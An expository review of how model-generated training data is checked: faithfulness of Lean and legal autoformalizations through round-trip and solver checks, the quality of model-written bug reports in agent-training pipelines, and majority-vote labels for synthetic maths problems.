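Language models serve as formalizers, which translate ordinary mathematical text into formal statements, and as provers, which look for proofs of those statements. Formalizers learn from texts paired with formal statements. Few people know both the mathematics and the formal language well enough to write these pairs, so developers have models generate them. Provers need many formal statements to practise on, and formalizers can produce these from textbooks and competition papers.

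If a formal statement means something different from the text it is paired with, the mismatch is a pair error in a formalizer's training data. The statement is still a sound exercise for a prover as long as it is true. It may be easier or odder than the original problem, but that only shifts the distribution of training problems.

### One theorem in three versions

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use the extreme value theorem as an example: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." Among sets of real numbers, the compact ones are those that are closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints. The paper gives three Lean versions for a compact set K of real numbers and a function f that is continuous on K:

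| Version | Assumes that K is nonempty | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | There is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x) |
| B | No | There is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x) |
| C | Yes | For every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) |

Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements, but only version A expresses the theorem. Version B is false, because the empty set is compact and contains no x. Version C is true but trivial, because x may depend on y, and choosing x = y proves the statement for any function on any set.

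Requiring a proof would remove version B and keep version C. Version B is also the most literal translation, since the English sentence doesn't mention that the set must be nonempty. Mathematicians assume this, so a good formalizer sometimes has to add a condition that the text leaves out.

In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19 percent of a leading formalizer's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports a larger gap between accepted and faithful translations for a model that could consult Lean while it worked. Lean accepted 87.2 percent of its translations of 227 university-level statements, but only 57.7 percent also passed review by two language models. These judges rejected some faithful translations, so the true gap is probably smaller. Lean's feedback accounted for most of the gain in accepted translations, but the judges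 rejected nearly half of those additional translations.

Human-written formal statements are also unreliable. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40 percent of those in miniF2F, a widely used collection of competition problems.

### Writing text for formal statements

*Multilingual Mathematical Autoformalization* (Jiang, Li and Jamnik, 2023) started from formal statements written by experts, 244,000 from Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs and 88,000 from mathlib4, Lean's main library. GPT-4 translated each one into English, at a total cost of about $3,500. This backward generation produced the MMA dataset. As in back-translation, a formalizer trained on these pairs learns to write the experts' formal statements and uses the machine-written English only as input.

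Translating from formal language into English is also easier than the reverse. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a text about "two roots" of x² − 3x + 2 = 0 that add up to 3. A model writing in English can leave out that the roots are different without confusing readers, but a model writing in Lean has to state it, because otherwise both roots could be 1. In an earlier test that they cite, on 371 university-level problems, OpenAI's Codex model correctly translated 62.3 percent into English and 13.4 percent into formal language.

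MMA has no filter. A later version of the paper, *Multi-language Diversity Benefits Autoformalization*, reports a hand check of 200 pairs, in which 81 of 100 Isabelle pairs and 67 of 100 Lean pairs were correct. It gives the overall rate as 74 percent, but Isabelle supplies nearly three quarters of the dataset, so a weighted estimate is 77 percent, which leaves roughly 75,000 faulty pairs. The table shows the errors found in the checked pairs. One pair can have several errors.

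| Error in the English text | Isabelle, of 100 | Lean, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood concept | 11 | 18 |
| Wrong type of object | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong assumption | 2 | 9 |
| Wrong conclusion | 2 | 6 |
| Invented content | 2 | 6 |

In one error, GPT-4 translated "eint", a type in Isabelle's library, as "extended integer". That term usually means the integers together with plus and minus infinity, but in this part of the library, the type contains the integers and plus infinity only. The English reads well, and finding the mistake requires looking up the type's definition. Jiang and colleagues considered an automatic filter for such errors "highly non-trivial".

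When GPT-4 leaves an assumption out of the English, a formalizer trained on the pair learns to write assumptions that aren't in its input. Version A of the extreme value theorem requires this, but elsewhere the formalizer could add conditions that the author never intended.

Training on MMA still helped. Before training, the small model Mistral 7B produced almost nothing usable. Afterwards, experts judged that 29 percent of its Isabelle translations and 31 percent of its Lean translations needed little or no correction. Even worse data seems to help provers. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which automatically formalized statements improved a prover although only about a quarter of them were completely correct.

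One failure may come from the style of the generated English. Given an exercise that began "Let p be an odd prime", a larger model trained on MMA left out that assumption and named its statement "let_p_odd_prime". Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model treated the opening sentence as the statement's name. Training on MMA could have made this more likely, because some of GPT-4's texts open with a name, as in 'The lemma named "eint_minus_le" assumes'. Textbook exercises don't begin like that, so even a pair with no errors can cause distribution shift.

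### From a legal rule to a formula and back

Many texts have no formal version in any library, and a model has to formalize them directly. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, developed a round-trip check for this situation. They tested it on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, with two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They didn't train a formalizer on the results, but the same check could filter training pairs. One model does all three translations:

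1. **Formalization.** The model turns the rule into a logical formula. It uses a fixed vocabulary, with terms for things like a vehicle's speed or the kind of road.
2. **Back-translation.** It turns the formula into English without seeing the rule.
3. **Re-formalization.** It turns this English into a second formula without seeing the first.

Z3, a solver for logical formulas, then searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes. The re-formalization is needed because a solver can compare formulas exactly but can't compare English texts. This comparison is stricter than matching the optimal values of two optimization problems, because it covers every situation that the vocabulary can describe.

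If the formulas differ, a model reads the rule, both formulas and the back-translation, and decides which translation went wrong first. The pipeline redoes that translation with the diagnosis in the prompt, then any later ones. It allows three rounds of repair. For comparison, the team tried two alternatives: redoing a randomly chosen translation, and starting over from the rule. The table shows how many rules passed. GPT-5.2 failed to produce a first formula for one wildlife rule, which leaves 76.

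| Rules | Translations by | Diagnosis by | Before repair | Random translation redone | Everything redone | Diagnosed translation redone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 traffic | Claude | Claude | 67 (45%) | 100 | 97 | 128 (85%) |
| 150 traffic | GPT | GPT | 92 (61%) | 118 | 127 | 124 (83%) |
| 150 traffic | GPT | Claude | 92 (61%) | – | – | 136 (91%) |
| 77 wildlife | Claude | Claude | 48 (62%) | 60 | 63 | 66 (86%) |
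| 76 wildlife | GPT | GPT | 51 (67%) | 59 | 65 | 60 (79%) |
| 76 wildlife | GPT | Claude | 51 (67%) | – | – | 72 (95%) |

Repair raised agreement a great deal, but the number of correct formulas did not necessarily rise as much. On the traffic rules, Claude's diagnoses placed the error in the formalization only 25 percent of the time, in the back-translation 21 percent, and in the re-formalization 55 percent. Repairing either of the last two steps doesn't change the first formula, which is the one that would go into a training pair.

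### How a dropped condition survives

Consider an invented rule: "A driver may pass on the right if the vehicle ahead is turning left and the road is clear."

1. The formalization drops a condition and gives: vehicle ahead turning left → may pass on the right.
2. The back-translation reads, "A driver may pass on the right if the vehicle ahead is turning left."
3. The re-formalization gives: vehicle ahead turning left → may pass on the right.

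Z3 finds no difference, so the rule passes even though its text has two conditions and its formula has only one. A formalizer trained on such text-formula pairs would learn to skip conditions.

Z3 compares the two formulas with each other, not with the original rule, so a single mistake in the formalization will pass if the model then translates accurately. The MathCAMPS pipeline for word problems compared its result with the original problem, so an error in a story could survive only if the translation back into symbols undid it. Amrollahi and colleagues also observe that back-translations tend to repeat the terms of the fixed vocabulary word for word, which probably makes re-formalization easier and an early mistake more likely to survive.

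If the formalization is right but the back-translation drops the condition, the second formula will lack it. Z3 then finds that the two formulas disagree when the vehicle ahead is turning left and the road is blocked, so the rule fails the check even though its first formula is correct.

The check is still somewhat informative, because a rule that is hard to translate once is usually hard to translate again. No repair method fixed 26 of the rules, and the team found four recurring causes: terms missing from the vocabulary, nested "and" and "or" conditions, exceptions, and numerical limits that depended on something else. Discarding such rules would remove many bad formulas but leave a formalizer with few examples of exceptions to learn from.

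A model can also expose the dropped condition by accident, if it has learned the real law and restores the condition during re-formalization. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, changed single numbers, symbols or steps in mathematical statements and proofs, and found that seven models often restored the original instead of translating the altered text. In one illustration, 2x = 14 is changed to 2x = 16, and a model with this tendency still writes 14. When this happens in the first translation, the formula doesn't match the text because it corrects an error that the text still contains, and accurate later translations preserve the correction.

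### Testing the meaning separately

Amrollahi and colleagues added a second test that does involve the original rule. They used BART, a small language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, to check whether each rule followed from its back-translation and vice versa. They counted the meaning as changed if BART labeled the two texts contradictory or unrelated.

Across all the repair experiments, BART flagged 16.2 percent of the rules with equivalent formulas and 28.7 percent of the rest. These figures count the same rules many times because they combine 14 sets of results from different models and repair methods. The difference existed before any repair, when the figures were 15.1 and 24.1 percent.

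BART may flag a faithful formula because the back-translation is clumsy or because BART handles legal language poorly. It can also miss the error in the passing example. The shortened rule allows everything that the original allows and more, so the original follows from it. BART would probably label such a pair as a stronger or weaker version of the same rule. The team didn't count those labels as changes in meaning, because BART often labeled wordy but faithful back-translations as stronger than the original. The 16.2 percent may therefore leave out many dropped conditions.

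A small human check gave milder results. One of the researchers read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful and three had minor errors. If passing were unrelated to faithfulness, a split at least this favourable would still occur about one time in five. Since eight of the 11 failed formulas were faithful, most of the failures must have come from a later translation, which fits the argument above.

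### A different model for the diagnosis

GPT-5.2 was poor at diagnosing errors in its own translations. It placed the error in the formalization in 83 percent of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97 percent for wildlife rules, so the pipeline had to redo all three translations almost every time. When Claude diagnosed the errors and GPT-5.2 still did the translations and repairs, the number of passing rules rose from 124 to 136 for traffic and from 60 to 72 for wildlife. Model calls per repair fell from 14.6 to 7.9 for traffic and from 26.4 to 6.1 for wildlife.

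Claude only chose which translation to redo. GPT still wrote both formulas, and Z3 still compared them. Because Claude didn't decide which pairs passed, this result isn't good evidence for checking one model's work with another. Claude's better choices brought the two formulas into agreement more often, but the accepted rules hardly became more faithful by BART's measure. With Claude's diagnoses, the flagged share fell from 13.7 to 12.5 percent for traffic and from 20.0 to 19.4 percent for wildlife.

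The improvement does not seem to come from using two different models either. Claude also diagnosed its own translations well, and much of GPT's trouble came from the prompt, which told the diagnosing model to examine the formalization first and stop at the first fault. When the team asked GPT to consider all three translations together, it blamed the formalization much less often: the share of such diagnoses fell from 84 to 9 percent for traffic and from 96 to 16 percent for wildlife. A test of independent checking would have to assign the re-formalization, or a direct comparison with the rule, to another model and count the remaining errors.

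### Accepted at both ends

A weaker round-trip test checks only whether a proof assistant accepts the formal statements. In *ITPEVAL*, Wu, George and Anandkumar (2026) ran this test on 100 miniF2F problems with five language models and four proof assistants: Lean 4, Isabelle, Rocq and HOL Light. Each model translated each problem into all four languages, wrote one English description from the four results, and translated that description back into all four languages. The models didn't have to prove the statements. The table combines results from the five models and leaves out empty outputs.

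| Proof assistant | First statement accepted | Second statement accepted | Both accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 | 53 of 491 | 56 of 493 | 36 |
| Isabelle | 42 of 489 | 21 of 490 | 10 |
| Rocq | 152 of 465 | 146 of 460 | 101 |
| HOL Light | 144 of 460 | 147 of 454 | 103 |

These numbers mostly reflect how well each model writes each language. For example, GPT-5.5 produced 91 of the 144 first statements that HOL Light accepted, but only 16 of the 53 that Lean accepted.

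A proof assistant's acceptance of a formal statement both before and after translation into English and back is weak evidence that the meaning survived. The proof assistant doesn't compare the two statements, so it would accept version A of the extreme value theorem before translation and version C after, just as it would accept version C both times. In this experiment, the English description draws on all four formal versions, so the second Lean statement may contain a condition from the Isabelle version that the first Lean statement lacked.

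A competition problem about logarithms shows how hard it is to say what counts as a change. The English text introduces three numbers greater than 1 and a positive number w. In the benchmark's Lean version, all four are natural numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made them real numbers, and they were still real numbers after the final translation. Wu and colleagues describe the result as a weaker statement, but it is more general, since natural numbers are also real numbers. It also fits the English text better, because that text never mentions whole numbers.

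Comparing the formal statements logically is harder in mathematics than in law. Any two theorems, even unrelated ones, are equivalent in the sense that each can be proved from the other, because a prover can ignore the first and prove the second from scratch. Versions A and C are equivalent in this sense. A traffic rule doesn't raise this problem, because its formula is true in some situations and false in others.

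Wu and colleagues therefore used a restricted test, in which a proof of one statement has to use the other and may take only certain simple steps. They applied it to 322 direct translations (not round trips) into Lean from the other three formal languages, all of which Lean had accepted. The test confirmed that 174 (54 percent) were equivalent to the reference and left the other 148 unconfirmed.

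The other 148 aren't necessarily wrong. In one of them, a model wrote x − y = 14,238 with natural numbers, where the reference used integers. Wu and colleagues call this version weaker, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero. But if the result is 14,238, x must exceed y by exactly that amount, so the two equations mean the same thing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that two other failures are equivalent to their references.

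### Comparing the translation with the original

A more direct check gives a model the text and the formal statement together. Mohammad and Sheikh compared several methods on more than 2,100 pairs of English and Lean statements, in which fixed rules had introduced the errors. They set the methods to wrongly flag no more than about 3 percent of faithful statements. Checking that Lean accepts the statement caught 11 percent of the errors. Translating the statement back into English and comparing the two texts caught 59 percent, and the direct check caught 63 percent.

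If 19 percent of translations are unfaithful, as in the pilot study, the back-translation filter would reduce that share to 9.0 percent and the side-by-side comparison to 8.2 percent. Real errors may be harder or easier to find than errors introduced by rules. Back-translation did worst on type errors, catching 40 percent of them, probably because English statements often don't specify the kind of number.

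Mohammad and Sheikh's own method, which uses Lean to check which of a list of test statements follow from the translation, caught 90 percent. In principle, this can't distinguish between two true theorems either, so its success may depend on the 30-second limit for each proof attempt.

Other evidence favours the side-by-side comparison more strongly. *claimcheck* (2026) cites an experiment from Mathesis, an earlier formalization project, on model-written Lean statements that people had labelled. With DeepSeek-V3 performing every step, the round trip scored 0.65 on F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms, and the side-by-side comparison scored 0.85.

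A judge that sees both texts can still misread them in the same way as the formalizer. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) compares the two clause by clause, checking that each part of the text has a counterpart in the formal version and vice versa. For the rule about passing on the right, such a check would require a counterpart for "the road is clear", which the formula lacks.

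## Bug reports written from code changes

Most software projects come with tests, so a computer can check a bug fix far more directly than the translation of a traffic rule. Each test runs part of the code and compares the result with what the developers expected. An agent here is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps. Training one to fix bugs requires broken code, a report describing the problem and tests to check the fix. Project histories contain few usable sets of all three. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) started with 29.5 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and ended with about 32,000 tasks. Other pipelines therefore break working code on purpose and have a model write the report.

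### Breaking code that works

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, made 50,137 tasks from 128 Python projects:

1. An agent installs a project and runs its tests. One of the researchers confirms that more than 80 percent pass.
2. A program or a model breaks something. It may swap an operator, rewrite a function from its description, or undo an old pull request.
3. The pipeline runs the tests again and keeps the change if at least one test that used to pass now fails. About half of the changes qualify.
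4. A model receives the change, the code of one failing test and the test output, along with a real bug report as a style example. It then writes a report.

In this backward pipeline, undoing the change always fixes the bug, and running the tests can check other fixes too. The report is the only part that isn't checked, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't test whether it is too vague or gives the solution away.

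Suppose a shop's software waives the shipping fee for orders of $50 or more, and the pipeline changes "at least 50" to "more than 50" in the code. A test that places an order for exactly $50 now fails. A good report would be "I paid shipping on a $50 order, but orders of $50 or more should ship free."

To produce fine-tuning data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to repair the bug, given the broken project and the report. It succeeded in 36 percent of 17,906 attempts. Training on 5,016 of the successful runs raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.8 to 40.2 percent. This benchmark contains 500 real tasks that people selected for clear descriptions and reliable tests.

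Keeping only successful runs also filters out some bad reports, since they rarely lead to a fix. But the failing tests stay in the project, where Claude can find and run them. Even if the report were only "Shipping costs are sometimes wrong", Claude could run the tests, see the $50 order fail and repair the code. The trained model would learn to rely on a failing test, which usually doesn't exist when a real customer complains.

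### The same bugs with four kinds of report

To find out how much the report matters, Yang and colleagues took 600 bugs made by undoing real pull requests and gave each bug four different reports, including the original human report and a fixed template filled with facts such as the faulty file or the name of a failing test. For each kind of report, they then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 259 successful runs by Claude.

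| Report | Successful runs by Claude | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 259 | 6.4% (± 1.5) |
| Code and output of a failing test | 390 | 7.3% (± 1.9) |
| Written by a model | 328 | 7.7% (± 1.5) |
| Original human report | 319 | 7.8% (± 1.8) |

Yang and colleagues conclude that model-written reports are comparable to real ones. The scores fit that conclusion but hardly establish it. The best and worst scores differ by seven of the 500 tasks. If the margins are standard errors, model-written reports could be almost 5 points worse or better than the originals, which is a wide range when all the scores are below 8. So the experiment can't rank the four kinds of report or show that any two are equally good.

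It also provides little evidence about bad reports, because a bug contributes training data only if Claude fixed it. The original reports may have been at a slight disadvantage, because the team recreated old bugs in the current version of each project, where details such as line numbers may no longer match.

The effect on the trained models' behaviour is much clearer. Developers usually begin by writing a short script that reproduces the bug. The model trained on model-written reports tried to do this in 379 of 500 runs, but the one trained on reports with test code did so in only 127. Test code already contains a way to reproduce the bug, so Claude could skip this step, and the trained model learned to skip it too. The real reports it was then given seldom include a finished test. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower score to this habit, but a difference of 0.4 points is too small to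 support that.

### Revealing the cause or leaving out requirements

A bug report can reveal too much or too little. For the shipping bug, "The fee function checks for more than 50 instead of at least 50" reveals the cause. The agent then only has to make a one-character edit, without searching the project or working out what went wrong. "Shipping costs are sometimes wrong" is too vague because it omits the $50 case that the test checks.

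A model that writes a bug report after reading the code change is prone to reveal the bug's cause. *SWE-Hub* (Baidu's Qianfan Team, 2026) has rules against this. Its pipeline looks for bugs whose symptoms appear far from the faulty code, so naming the right file would remove most of the difficulty. Each report must give the expected and observed behaviour, steps to reproduce the problem and a little evidence, such as a log. It must not name the changed function or file as the cause, propose a fix or explain the cause in terms of the code. A filter rejects reports that break these rules.

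Where possible, the pipeline also writes a small program to trigger the symptom and runs it to confirm that the symptom occurs. This ties the report to the software's actual behavior, which the style rules can't do. But a report can follow every rule and still leave out a case that the tests check.

Badertdinov and colleagues were less strict in an additional collection of more than 120,000 tasks, for which a model writes each description from a pull request and its code. They tell the model to leave out file names, code and algorithms, but also to include a section called "Root Cause", which encourages it to reveal information that the Qianfan Team tell their model to hide. A model compared 509 such descriptions with reference descriptions and judged that 23.0 percent contained implementation details missing from the reference, and 2.4 percent contained an explicit solution. The references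 came from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark whose descriptions already include detailed requirements, so a comparison with ordinary user reports would probably find more leaks.

Omissions are harder to avoid when a task adds something new to the software. The tests may call a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. Badertdinov and colleagues have a model extract the names that the tests use, so that developers can add them to the description. Adding the names reveals part of the solution, but the task may be impossible without them.

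### A filter for unclear reports

For their main collection, Badertdinov and colleagues use reports written by people and filter out unclear ones. Three models read each report, along with the fix and its tests, and rate the report from 0 (clear) to 3 (almost impossible to understand). A task stays only if all three rate the report as adequate. This step cut the collection by 20 percent, from 41,349 to 33,049 tasks.

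The team tested the rating prompt on 1,699 reports that human annotators had already rated. The annotators agreed with 83 percent of the prompt's "unclear" ratings, but the prompt flagged only 10 percent of the reports they had rated unclear. The paper calls these figures precision and recall. They match its accuracy figure only if they refer to unclear reports and about 38 percent of the reports were unclear. In the filter formula, a is then 0.62, s is about 0.99 and e is 0.90, so filtering raises the share of clear reports from 62 to just 64 percent.

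Requiring approval from all three models must catch more unclear reports than this. But if 38 percent of the 41,349 reports were unclear, then at least 22 percent of those left would still be unclear, and more if the filter also removed clear ones. The human standard was strict, since a report counted as unclear if any of its three annotators thought so. An agent could probably work with many of these reports. Still, the team chose this prompt because its flags were the most reliable, and choosing on that basis protects good reports more than it excludes bad ones.

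### Rebuilding the code from its description

Ratings are opinions about a text. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, proposed testing what a description enables a model to do. A model describes a piece of code in ordinary language. A model then rebuilds that piece from the description and the surrounding code, without seeing the original. For a piece of code x, the round-trip correctness is

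RTC(x) = average of sim(x, x̂)

over several descriptions and several rebuilt versions x̂ for each. With tests available, sim is 1 if the rebuilt version passes them and 0 if it fails. Since a model can often guess the missing piece from the surrounding code, they also measure how much better it does with the description than with an uninformative placeholder.

A method designed to evaluate language models could also test bug reports. A solver would get the broken project and the report, but not the failing tests, and make eight attempts to fix the bug. It would make eight more without the report, and another eight with a failing test visible. If it never succeeds without the report but succeeds five times with it, the report contains what the solver needs. If it never succeeds with the report but succeeds six times with the test, the report probably leaves something out.

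Claude's attempts in *SWE-smith* resemble this check, except that Claude could find the tests. Hiding the tests would make the check stricter, but it would still favour reports that give away the solution, as other round-trip checks do. A pipeline that uses round-trip correctness to catch omissions therefore also needs to filter out reports that leak the solution.

### Whether the bugs are realistic

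In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) argue that deliberate bugs differ from the ones developers make by accident. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to add a feature to a project without breaking anything, and kept the result if an existing test failed. If none failed, Claude continued changing the code until one did. A model then wrote a bug report from the test output.

As a test of realism, a model sorted the bugs into ten types, such as logic errors and missing imports. The feature bugs were spread over the types in much the same way as real ones, while the *SWE-smith* bugs were concentrated among logic errors. The feature bugs were less realistic in size, changing 4.2 files and adding 416 lines on average, compared with 1.2 files and 6 lines for SWE-bench Verified. Part of this gap arises because the feature-bug figures cover a whole new feature and the SWE-bench Verified figures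 cover only a fix.

Neither measure takes the reports into account, and some of the nine that the paper prints are poor. One concerns Faker, a library that generates made-up names and addresses. Claude had added a new category for technology, and an old test failed because it expected a fixed list of categories. The report presents the new category as an error, so the obvious fix is to delete it, although a developer who wanted the feature would have updated the list in the test.

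In another report, the supposed bug is that a function can't stack a table with three columns on top of tables with four. Stacked tables need the same number of columns, so no correct program could do this and the problem is ill-posed. A report about Pydantic, a data-checking library, mentions import problems but gives no error message, and its sample script contains only code that should run normally. Sonwane and colleagues chose these reports to illustrate types of bug, so the examples don't show how common such faults are.

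Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, asked people about realism. They reversed 13,407 real bug fixes and trained a small Qwen model on them, so that it learned to turn correct code into buggy code. In a variant called SWE-at-Scale+, the model first describes the change in words and a second model carries it out. The reports come from the same kind of prompt as in *SWE-smith*. The team used three measures:

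- Human Preference Rate: three experienced engineers compare a generated report and code change with a real pair from the same context, and vote on which they would be more likely to meet at work. The rate is the share of votes that the generated pair wins.
- Usability Rate: the share of starting points for which at least one of up to five attempts breaks a passing test with a change that people consider non-trivial.
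- Pass@1: the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt.

The preference rate was 55.9 percent for SWE-at-Scale and 61.2 percent for SWE-at-Scale+. If the engineers couldn't tell generated pairs from real ones, we would expect about 50 percent. A higher rate means that they found the generated pairs more typical than the real ones, but not that the generated pairs are more like real ones. Perhaps model-written reports are tidier, or real bugs are stranger than people expect. The engineers also judged the report and the change together, so we can't tell from the rate which one they preferred.

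The usability rates were 72.6 and 94.0 percent. They depend only on the code, so a task with a misleading report still counts as usable.

### Harder bugs or poorer reports?

Both teams take low solve rates as a sign that the bugs are difficult. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41.4 percent of the feature bugs in *BugPilot*, compared with 65.9 percent of the *SWE-smith* bugs. The next table gives Pass@1 for four agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments. All the generated bugs are in files that also contained SWE-bench Verified bugs.

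| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real) | 91.8% | 69.6% | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| Deliberate bugs, as in *SWE-smith* | 79.9% | 35.8% | 57.8% | 64.0% |
| Feature bugs, as in *BugPilot* | 58.6% | 37.9% | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| SWE-at-Scale | 48.5% | 31.7% | 42.2% | 44.4% |
| SWE-at-Scale+ | 33.2% | 16.8% | 35.3% | 37.0% |

A low solve rate can also come from a report that omits what the tests require. On the 600 bugs with four kinds of report, Claude had 259 successful runs with templates and 390 with test code. If it tried each bug once, changing only the report raised the solve rate from 43 to 65 percent.

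Badertdinov and colleagues found an even larger gap between different tasks. They had a model flag tasks with problems such as vague descriptions, unstated names or tests of unrelated code, then compared flagged and clean tasks with similar languages and fix sizes. Given three attempts, GLM-4.7 solved 34 percent of the clean tasks and 6 percent of the flagged ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28 and 8 percent. Some of the flags concern the tests rather than the description, so poor reports don't account for the whole gap.

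The deliberate bugs in the table also show that difficulty is not the full explanation. Yang and colleagues used a model trained on human ratings to rate tasks from 1 (easy) to 9 (hard). Deliberate bugs averaged 3.3, and SWE-bench Verified tasks averaged 4.0. Many of the deliberate bugs were simple mix-ups of variables. Yet GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash solved only about 60 percent of Chen and colleagues' deliberate bugs, compared with nearly all of the real ones. Poor bug reports could explain this gap, but so could training data, since the real bugs and their fixes have been public for years.

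Model-written reports aren't always worse. On the 600 recreated bugs, they led to 328 successful runs, compared with 319 for the original reports. Each of those bugs came from a real pull request that dealt with a particular problem. For a feature bug, the model has to turn one failing test and hundreds of new lines of code into a sensible complaint, which gives it more chances to go wrong. I therefore expect poor reports to explain more of the low solve rate in *BugPilot* than in *SWE-smith*.

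Training results don't establish how faithful the reports are, because the trained model imitates only successful runs, and the worst reports seldom lead to one. Sonwane and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model a second round of training on 1,200 successful runs. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.9 to 51.9 percent when those runs were on feature bugs, and to 50.5 percent when they were on more *SWE-smith* bugs. A 14-billion-parameter model's score fell from 41.1 to 40.4 percent after the same kind of training on feature bugs.

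A more direct test would keep the hard bugs but replace their reports with careful human-written ones that don't reveal the cause. If agents then did much better, it would mean the original reports had made the bugs harder to fix.

### Training without written reports

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, write no bug reports. Their reasons are that a program can't easily judge the quality of free-form text and that good written reports are scarce compared with the number of bugs a model can create.

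One model serves as both bug injector and solver. The injector breaks a project, then removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. The solver receives those test changes in reverse and has to make the code pass the original tests. For the shipping bug, the solver would receive the test with the $50 order instead of a customer's complaint. The tests come from the project itself, which avoids many of the faults of model-written tests.

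The pipeline also checks that every changed file contributes to the bug. It restores one file at a time to its correct version, and at least one failing test must then pass. Neither *SWE-smith* nor *BugPilot* has a comparable check for each sentence of a bug report.

Reinforcement learning trains both roles. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the injector's reward for a valid bug is

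1 − 1.8s when s is between 0 and 1

−0.8 when s is exactly 0 or 1

The injector's reward is 0.78 for a bug that the solver fixes in one of eight attempts and −0.58 for one that it fixes in seven of eight. With written reports, this reward would encourage the injector to write vague ones, since leaving out the $50 case would make an easy bug look hard. Using tests as the task description removes that incentive but doesn't guarantee good bugs. With a simple prompt, the injector ended up making superficial one-line changes, so the team told it to remove larger pieces of code or undo past changes.

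Training this way raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro. It also did better than the same model trained on tasks with human-written or human-curated reports, even though both benchmarks describe their tasks in ordinary language. The model could evidently apply what it had learned from tests to written reports. But a solver that always starts from an exact test gets no practice interpreting a vague customer report such as "Shipping costs are sometimes wrong."

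## Maths and coding problems written first and solved afterwards

When a language model writes a maths or coding problem first and solves it afterwards, nothing guarantees that the answer is right, or even that the problem has one. By contrast, working code provides the fix for an artificial bug, and an equation provides the answer to a word problem written from it.

Developers accept this risk because they want more varied problems. In *OpenMathInstruct-2*, Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 256,000 solutions to competition problems and varied the number of different problems covered. Accuracy was more than 10 points lower with 1,000 problems than with 6,500. People have written a limited number of competition problems, so the team had a model write more.

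### New problems from old ones

Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, did all the writing:

1. It reads five examples of a problem turned into a similar one, then does the same with a problem from GSM8K or MATH.
2. Rules remove malformed questions.
3. A search finds the five most similar questions in four test sets. Llama compares the new question with each of them twice, once in each order. If it calls any pair a paraphrase, the pipeline drops the question.
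4. Llama writes 32 solutions to each remaining question, and the most frequent final answer becomes the pseudo-label.
5. The pipeline keeps the solutions that reach this answer.

This produced about 592,000 new questions with 11 million solutions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on these and 3 million solutions to the original problems solved 67.8 percent of the MATH test set, compared with 51.9 percent for Meta's own instruction-tuned version.

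The prompt tells Llama to keep problems "reasonable and solvable", but no step checks whether a question makes sense. The most common answer among the 32 solutions becomes the label, with no minimum number of votes. If four solutions agree and the other 28 all give different answers, the answer with four votes is used. The finished dataset has an average of 29 solutions per GSM8K-style question and 17 per MATH-style question. Rules about length and format removed some of the missing solutions, but many of them probably disagreed with the majority.

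The team tested stricter votes on a smaller batch:

| Votes required, out of 32 | Training pairs | Accuracy on held-out MATH questions |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 381,000 | 50.1% |
| 8 | 339,000 | 49.2% |
| 16 | 254,000 | 44.4% |
| 24 | 160,000 | 42.0% |

These results don't show that weak majorities are usually right. A stricter vote improves accuracy, but it leaves less training data and removes hard questions first.

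A correct final answer doesn't guarantee a correct solution. One existing problem is to find the probability of rolling a sum of 15 with two eight-sided dice. A solution by a small Llama model counts two ways to do it, 3 and 12 or 4 and 11, although neither die has an 11 or a 12. The answer, 2/64 or 1/32, is still right because there are also two real ways, 7 and 8 or 8 and 7.

Toshniwal and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in the large model's solutions to existing problems, keeping only solutions with the right answer. Their automatic judges flagged between 6 and 12 percent, and a hand check of 20 flagged solutions found about 60 percent to be wrong. That suggests faulty reasoning in 4 to 7 percent of the solutions, plus any the judges missed. Removing the flagged solutions made no clear difference to the trained model. The judges flagged 45 to 67 percent of the small Llama model's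 solutions.

### Removing copies of test questions

The paraphrase search removed about 50,000 of 569,000 MATH-style questions. One test question asks how many ways six people can sit around a table if Fred and Gwen insist on sitting opposite each other. Llama had written the same question with Alice and Bob in place of Fred and Gwen. The wording differs enough that a search for shared word sequences would miss the match.

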